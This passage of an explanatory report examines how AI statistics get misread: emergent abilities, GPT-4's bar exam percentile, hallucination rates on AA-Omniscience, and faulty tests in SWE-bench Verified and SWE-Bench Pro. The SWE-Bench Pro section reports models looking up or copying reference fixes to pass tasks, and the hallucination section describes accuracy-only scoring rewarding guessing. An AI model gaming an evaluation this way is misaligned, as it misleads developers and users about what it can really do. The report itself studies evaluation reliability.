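Other researchers have since looked for abrupt changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports them in small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The review does not settle which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanism.

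### Predicting the next model

Someone who tracks whole answers for the first three models in the table sees scores of about 0%, 3% and 17%, and will probably be surprised by a score of 59%. Tracking digits instead gives 30%, 50% and 70%, from which they can predict both the 90% and the 59%. The practical value of the Stanford argument depends on whether this works for tasks less simple than arithmetic. Schaeffer led a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), whose title acknowledges that such predictions had often failed.

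Predicting how abilities change with scale is still unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On some of the other tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls before it rises, so not all the irregular tasks show sudden jumps. Well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. The paper also relies on a newer finding, similar to Du's, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once their loss is equal. But knowing that two models will have the same abilities isn't enough to predict what those abilities will be.

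The most promising recent method, from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), follows the Stanford reasoning closely. The team reasoned that a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps when it reads them. They showed models full worked solutions and recorded how well each model predicted the next token. These measures improved smoothly during training, and the team used them to forecast accuracy at 18 times the training computation, with about half the error of existing methods. The measures also ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks more accurately than loss on ordinary text did. Their rank correlation with actual performance was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss, where 1 is a perfect match.

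So some jumps that looked unpredictable in 2022 would probably be less surprising now. But the method needs a worked solution to a known task, so it doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test. As of late 2026, researchers still have no general way to predict the scale at which a new ability will appear.

### "Debunked"

The Stanford paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and some readers took it as proof that emergent abilities don't exist. The US House Science Committee wrote that the paper had led to Wei and colleagues' work being "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", according to CSET. But Schaeffer and colleagues write in their limitations section that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also acknowledge in their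 appendix that one step relies on an approximation that is not rigorous.

Much of the early coverage already left out the word "some". Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers* applied the finding to emergent abilities as a whole. The team encouraged this by telling Vice in an email that "there's no giant leap of capability". A news item from Stanford's own AI institute, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), went further, saying "we don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence. The paper's tests of arithmetic, BIG-bench results and small image models cannot support that forecast.

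AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng drew a similar conclusion in the 2024 letter *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. Ng argued that an AI's ability to deceive would grow gradually, like a child's, leaving "plenty of time to spot issues in advance". His argument assumes that someone is tracking a measure that rises early, and that new models arrive in small steps. The three PaLM models increased in size about eightfold at each step. With steps that large, a developer could go from a model that almost never completes a dangerous task to one that often does, with no model in between.

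Quanta's 2024 article kept the two questions separate, explaining why a different metric can make a jump vanish while noting that nobody disputes that large models can do things small ones can't. Researchers have been less consistent. *Emergence* (2025) reports more than 5,500 citations of Wei and colleagues' paper, and newer work still cites either side as settled. The 2025 study of miniature models describes PaLM's results as discontinuous jumps, while *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes seemingly sharp emergence largely to the metric. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested, which fits the evidence better.

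## Bar exam percentiles and hallucination rates: percentages read against the wrong group

The public can misread a correctly calculated percentage by taking it as a share of the wrong group. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a bar exam, but the figure probably came from comparing the model with test takers who had mostly failed before. In 2025 and 2026 some writers mistook the "hallucination rate" in a test of factual knowledge for the share of all answers that are wrong, although the rate leaves out every question a model gets right.

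### How a bar exam score becomes a percentile

Many US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work, which consists of six essays and two practical tasks. Each half counts for up to 200 points, and the most common pass mark is 270. OpenAI reported a total of 298 for GPT-4, with 158 on the multiple choice and 140 on the written half. (The researchers who ran the exam for OpenAI gave the total as 297.)

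GPT-4's bar exam scores are scaled. It got about 151 of the 200 multiple-choice questions right. The scorer multiplies that number by 190/200, which gives about 144, and looks up the result in a conversion chart, which gives 158. This calculation doesn't compare GPT-4 with anyone, so to get a percentile, someone must choose a group of people and work out what share of them scored lower.

The organisation that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles for the total score, so OpenAI's "top 10%" figure for GPT-4 must have come from somewhere else. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the sources in OpenAI's technical report and found that none of them covered this exam. He found a more likely source in a footnote to an early draft by Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam. They used "a percentile chart from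 a recent exam administration" to put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile.

Illinois used to publish percentile charts for its similar exam, which was offered in February and July. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February 2019 but around the 70th on the latest July chart. Most people who sit the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 Illinois candidates were repeat takers.

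Suppose a score beats 60% of first-time takers and 90% of repeat takers. If repeat takers make up 23% of the group, the national estimate for July, the score is at the 67th percentile (0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 90). If they make up 60%, as in Illinois that February, it is at the 78th. The real gap between the two charts was wider than these 11 points, perhaps because February's first-time takers are also weaker than July's.

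### GPT-4 against four groups

Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, estimated where GPT-4's scores would fall in stronger groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
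| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows rest on assumptions, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-time scores. Martínez assumed a bell curve centred on 287.6, twice the average first-time score on the multiple choice, and estimated its spread from pass rates in New York. On this curve, 31 of every 100 first-time takers score below 270 and fail, while 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 31 of the 69 who passed below GPT-4, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is the figure in his tables for a score of 300.)

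The 15th percentile for written work is less certain. Martínez estimated it by assuming that everyone who scored below 135 on that half failed the exam, and removing them, though a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the resulting errors on the two halves to balance out.

In comments quoted by Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommended comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers as the fairest option, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare it with actual lawyers. Both choices are reasonable, but Martínez himself points out a weakness in the second. Candidates gain little from scoring higher than they need to pass, so they have no strong reason to aim for it.

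The prompt affected the percentile too. In Martínez's tests, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer each one, and 79.5% when given worked examples and more detailed instructions. That 8.6-point difference moved it from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-time takers. Many candidates score near the middle, so a test-taker can pass a lot of them with a small gain in marks.

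### The essay grades and the pass

All these percentiles depend on OpenAI's reported score being correct. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% accuracy against the original 75.7%, but doubted the marks for written work. Official graders use a detailed guide for each question, train for the job, and practise on 30 essays to make their marking consistent. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, and the scores those answers received are unknown. The graders were lawyers on the research team who at first knew which answers came from GPT-4. Independent lawyers later marked blinded samples and gave equal or higher grades, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had no official guide or training either.

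Small errors in this marking would change the percentile considerably. If GPT-4's true score on the written half of the exam were nine points lower, its percentile for that half would drop from the 42nd to the 24th among first-time takers.

GPT-4 would still have passed. Katz and colleagues had argued that any errors in their marking were unlikely to change that result, and Martínez largely agrees. GPT-4's total was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so to fail, its written score would have to drop from 140 to below 112, and only about 4% of first-time takers score that low. GPT-4 also did far better than GPT-3.5, which Martínez puts at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers. But "top 10%" did not fairly describe how GPT-4 compared with people training to be lawyers, and the error is harder to excuse because OpenAI had described its percentiles as conservative.

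The early headlines mostly repeated the percentile. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* also gave the score and compared it with Arizona's pass mark of 273, so readers could check the more reliable claim. Forbes wrote, in a headline that Martínez cites, that GPT-4 beats 90% of "lawyers trying to pass the bar".

This correction took much longer to reach the press than the corrections to the 2023 papers on GPT-4's decline and its perfect MIT score. Martínez posted a first version in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's launch. Tech Brew (2024) and the New York State Bar Association, in Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, reported on it the following April, after a journal had published it. Live Science wrote in its headline that GPT-4 "didn't even break the 70th percentile". That is true when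 GPT-4 is compared with July takers or first-time takers, but the headline repeats the original mistake of giving a percentile without naming the group.

### What the hallucination rate leaves out

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe its 6,000 short factual questions in *AA-Omniscience*. The questions cover six fields, including law, health and software, and the researchers kept only those that were hard for leading models. The models cannot search the web, and their prompt states that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

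The company reports three main figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model gets right. The net score, which the company first called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declined questions count as zero. The third is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in this formula. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

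| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 24 | 28 |
| Declined | 16 | 42 |
| Hallucination rate | 24/40 = 60% | 28/70 = 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 28% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 24/84 = 29% | 28/58 = 48% |
| Net score | 36 | 2 |

Model A has the worse hallucination rate but gives fewer wrong answers than Model B. An answer from B is also much more likely to be wrong. B's only advantage is that it declined to answer 60% of the questions it didn't get right, whereas A declined 40%.

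The two rates also cover different questions, because each is calculated only from the questions that model missed. A missed 40 and B missed 70, and A's 40 are probably harder on average. As a model learns more facts, the easier questions drop out of its denominator, so its rate can rise even if it gives fewer wrong answers than before.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The share of all questions a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it didn't get right. The last column below shows this figure for several models.

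Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had the highest net score at the time, 13, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the version introduced in October 2026, gives the rates for Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

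| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | at least 66% | 59% | at most 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | about 66% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | about 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | – | 4% | under 4% |

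(Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's is a minimum, because it ranked above Opus 5.5.)

The two models from 2025 resemble B and A in the example. Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of Gemini 3 Pro's, but leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 43% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of the 2026 models, after Claude Fable 5.2. Its 59% hallucination rate means that it usually guessed when it couldn't answer correctly, but at least two thirds of all its responses were right. Carbon was somewhat less accurate than Opus 5.5 but had a higher net score, 54 against 48, because it declined many of the questions it would have got wrong.

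Scores from 2025 and late 2026 are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores without any change in the models. The hallucination rate should move less than accuracy, because questions a model answers correctly never counted towards its hallucination rate.

### "Hallucinates 4.2% of the time"

Many reports didn't state the denominator of the hallucination rate, and a few gave the wrong one. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defined the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". The next sentence gave Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%.

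Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote on the site Auton AI News that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss seems to have given Carbon the figure for Argon, since Artificial Analysis lists 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon. "Of the time" would be wrong for either model, because the rate is a share of only the questions a model did not answer correctly. If, as Voss writes, the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, a rate of 4.2% would mean wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. Reading the rate as a share of all answers normally makes a model look less reliable than it is, but here the two mistakes roughly cancelled out, since Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions.

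Tom's Hardware also overlooked Argon. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" in the headline. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, was more careful, reporting in VentureBeat that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon "on a factual-knowledge test".

Other headlines were vague rather than wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported a hallucination rate of 86% for a model whose accuracy, 57%, was the highest of any at the time. By the same calculation as before, about 37% of its answers were wrong. Wrong answers were therefore frequent on this test of hard questions, but less than half as frequent as a reader would assume from "86%". An earlier Decoder article, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*,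 explained the rate better, saying that a high value indicates "overconfidence, not ignorance".

Artificial Analysis's own wording adds to the confusion. It wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling Sol "hallucinate at a rate of 59% and 55%", which sounds like a share of everything the models write. The company explains in the next sentence that the figure measures guessing, but that explanation is lost when people quote only the number.

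### Why measure guessing separately

Leaving correct answers out of the rate makes sense because, if it were a share of all questions, a model could lower it by learning more facts, even if it still made up an answer whenever it lacked the right one. Users usually can't tell a made-up answer from a real one, so it is useful to know how a model responds when it lacks the right answer. Jackson and colleagues publish accuracy and the net score alongside the rate, and they warn against assuming that their groupings of models apply to questions of a different difficulty.

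The rate is still an imperfect measure of guessing, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40 questions, guesses at 20 and gets four right. It guessed half the time, but its hallucination rate is 16/36, or 44%. A model can also score zero by declining every question, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful.

Artificial Analysis built the benchmark partly in response to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models first learn from text would lead them to make some errors even if the text contained none. They say evaluations help these errors persist because most tests score only accuracy. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", which scores zero. Developers who train their models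 to do well on such tests are training them to guess.

If Model A guessed at the 16 questions it had declined and got two right, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 62%, and this would count as progress in an accuracy ranking. But it would also give 14 more wrong answers. Its hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 100%, and its net score would fall from 36 to 24.

OpenAI's own models kept guessing for some time after the paper came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the drop must have come from the newer model declining to answer more often rather than knowing more. A model can also raise its score on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index by admitting more often that it doesn't know. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributed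 Argon's gains on the index partly to "lower hallucinations".

How often a model should decline depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model should guess only if it has a better than 50% chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is harsh, since a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to a one-in-three chance. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

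## Coding benchmarks with broken tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had helped create. AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI had found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, and some readers again applied a percentage to the wrong group, taking it as a share of all 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too. By then the best score on Pro was 80.3%, although the highest possible score would be about 70% if broken tasks were impossible to pass.

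### How a project's own tests mark a patch

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real problem reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone had already fixed each issue and supplied tests with the fix. These tests are short programs that run the code and check what it does. The model gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to that code, without seeing the tests.

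The scorer then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes after the human fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch that fails any test in either group scores zero.

This method takes little effort, since the tests already exist and a computer can run them. But developers write such tests to confirm that their own fix works. They have no reason to make the tests accept every other correct fix, and they may have agreed on details in a discussion that the model cannot read.

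OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The tests required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had settled on while discussing the fix. A model would fail if it made the setting work or worded the warning differently.

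OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious fault. The developers reported tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which it admitted was probably too many, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified and 16% on the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among tasks that the developers had rated equally difficult, so the increase didn't come only from choosing easier tasks.

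### Narrow and wide tests

Over six months in 2025 and 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported.

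They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The most common fault, in 49 tasks, was a narrow test, which requires one particular way of writing the fix. One issue asked for Pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, labels that show what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by name. A patch that does the same job without a function of that name fails, although the issue never mentions that function.

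Another 26 tasks had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. In one, a developer had fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a single change. The task description mentions only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

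### Solutions from memory

OpenAI also abandoned Verified because of contamination, which it first noticed when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had gained this parameter in about version 4.1, and its solution included it.

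On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. However, OpenAI did not show that the rise came from these tasks. The Django example is also ambiguous, because a developer who knew later versions of Django could have made the same guess without having seen the benchmark.

OpenAI found clearer evidence in a further experiment, in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns and tried to get them to reveal what they remembered. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

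These models had clearly been trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI published hand-picked examples and no count of the tasks each model could reproduce from memory, so nobody can work out how many points came from memorization. Its conclusion that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" is plausible, but the published evidence does not measure this.

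### 59.4% of 138 tasks

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed. That figure is a share of the tasks OpenAI selected for review, and the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500 in Verified. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure, so this group was bound to have a higher share of faulty tasks than the full benchmark. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had tests that rejected correct work, a score of 80.9% would have been very hard to explain.

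The true share is probably somewhat above 16%, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read the description and tests of every task, and counted a task only if both models flagged its tests as rejecting some reasonable, correct fix. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 23%. In one, for example, the issue is that a Django date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year, but the tests also require the exact output "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue.

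Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Counting these would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 highest-scoring systems, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of these patches are probably wrong, since looser tests can let incorrect patches pass. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

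### Wrong patches that pass

Verified's tests also accept some wrong patches, which has made scores too high. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests, corrected the program that reads the test results, and found 169 wrong patches that Verified had accepted. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stricter tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, almost 20%, which moved the first-place system down to fifth.

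The *SWE-ABS* team rejected an average of about 73 patches for each of the 30 leading systems it examined, which would lower the average score by about 15 points. Aggarwal and Hu's correction would raise scores by 7 to 12 points. Both estimates may be too large, because new tests can also be too strict, and the *SWE-ABS* team had to repair its own on 53 tasks. Still, they suggest that the two kinds of error may roughly cancel out in the average score on Verified, even though many individual pass/fail results are wrong.

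METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the tests with human judgement by asking maintainers of the original projects to review patches that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, though a maintainer can reject a patch that works, for instance because the code is hard to read. METR did not send them patches that had failed. It assumed that they would reject all of those and called this assumption fairly reasonable, although OpenAI had reported two weeks earlier that Verified often rejects correct work.

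### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its tasks usually need larger changes than those in Verified. Each problem description comes with a list of requirements to make the hidden tests fairer. OpenAI said Pro was imperfect but seemed to suffer less from contamination. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it reported in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

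*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests checked too little. One task asks for a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, from the Flipt project, the original developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests predate the fix, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

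Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random Pro tasks and used a language model to judge whether the patches were correct. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Pro's tests "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time", accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, and gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all trials.

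Those three statements can't all be true as most readers would understand them. If the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, the overall error rate would lie between those two figures. It can be about a third only if both figures are shares of all trials, which add up to 32.5%. Datacurve itself gives the figures as "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", without a denominator.

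If the figures are shares of all trials, the tests rejected a larger share of correct patches than VentureBeat's wording suggests. For example, if half of the trials passed, 41.5% of all trials were correct and passed, while 24% were correct but failed. The tests would then have rejected 24 out of every 65.5 correct patches, or 37%. But all these figures depend on one model's judgement and only 30 tasks, so a few bad tasks could change them substantially. Datacurve also had a product to promote, and reported error rates of about 1% or less for DeepSWE. *TestJack* (2026) later found underspecified prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

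### OpenAI's audit of Pro

In July OpenAI published a larger audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from the rest of the project. A researcher made the final decision and counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

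OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. This time the percentages refer to the whole benchmark, though neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts", and added categories for tests that check too little and for misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project, in which the description asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two.

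OpenAI retracted its recommendation and did not name a replacement. It also said that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### What 80.3% implies

A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The model must then have passed at least 75 broken tasks, about a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one.

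The general relationship is simple. Let b be the share of broken tasks, g the pass rate on them, and a the pass rate on sound tasks. The published score s is then

s = (1 − b)a + bg

Since a cannot be more than 1, g must be at least (s − (1 − b))/b. With s = 0.803 and b = 0.3, that is 0.103/0.3, or about 0.34. This minimum depends on whose count of broken tasks we use, and g must be higher if the model failed any sound tasks.

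| Share of tasks broken | Pass rate on broken tasks if the model solved every sound task | Pass rate on broken tasks if it solved 90% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and researcher) | 28% | 55% |
| 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 34% | 58% |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 42% | 62% |

To correct a published score, we can rearrange the formula as a = (s − bg)/(1 − b). With b = 0.3, a score of 80.3% becomes 93% if the model passed half of the broken tasks, but 76% if it passed nine tenths of them. If it passed broken and sound tasks equally often, the score needs no correction. So we cannot tell whether a benchmark's scores are too low or too high just from knowing that 30% of its tasks are broken.

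On Verified, Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, for an overall score of about 75%. The broken tasks lowered the score by 13 points. Some of the gap between the two pass rates may exist because flagged tasks are harder in other ways, but it was more than 50 points at every level of difficulty.

### How models pass broken tasks

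Lenient tests are one explanation for the high pass rate on Pro's broken tasks. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests check too little, and a model can pass such a task with incomplete work. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. But a model that passed all of those tasks and every sound one would still have to pass about a fifth of the other broken tasks to reach 80.3%.

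Models also had access to the answers. Scale's test environment included each project's full history, which contained the human fix. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. These lookups accounted for 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale's own revision of the benchmark, reports that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes are worth almost 16 points.

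Some models may have memorized the fixes. In February, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though none of the models it probed could recite a complete fix. Two months later, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 included a note beside the Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

Finally, a model can meet an unstated requirement without cheating. A programmer who follows a project's conventions will often choose the same error message or list order as its developers. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks because the tests required such details, though people had rated those tasks as fine. Nearly all the leading systems passed them, so an unfair test can still reject few correct patches. Nobody has published how much each of these explanations contributed to the 80.3%.

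### OpenAI's interests and the evidence

Some observers suspected that OpenAI dropped each benchmark when it became inconvenient. In February, The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. Suspicion grew in July. The Chinese news item *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (Sina, 2026) reported complaints that OpenAI had turned against Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5 on it. OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, the day after the audit, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

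OpenAI did have something to gain. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of coding agents, GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

But Artificial Analysis made that change because models could copy the answers, and it did so in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction. OpenAI's audit also required five engineers to review each of 286 tasks, or 1,430 reviews in total. OpenAI could hardly have organised that in response to a rival's new score, though it could have chosen when to publish. And in February it had given up a benchmark that it had built and promoted itself.

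The strongest support for the July audit comes from Scale, which had reason to defend its own product. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Just over half of these 480 repairs and removals dealt with the grading files or the test environment rather than overly strict tests. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions did not state. Aggarwal and Hu independently flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks for overly strict tests.

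Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that Scale kept, with the internet blocked. This suggests that faulty tasks had caused most of the best models' remaining failures on Pro. The score may be slightly inflated, because Scale found some of the faulty tasks by examining where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, and removed any faulty tasks it could not repair. OpenAI's best model in Scale's comparison, GPT-6 Astra, came fourth with 96.9%, behind two models from Anthropic and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

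OpenAI could have addressed more of the suspicion by naming the tasks it considered broken. Ganhotra, who wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, notes that OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks without labels for individual tasks. So outsiders cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

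## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. The games and scoring formula were the same. The main difference was the harness, which determined how much of its earlier work the model could keep between moves. OpenAI advertised the higher score, and some news sites compared it with the 7.8% an older model had scored in the more restrictive harness.

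### Games without instructions

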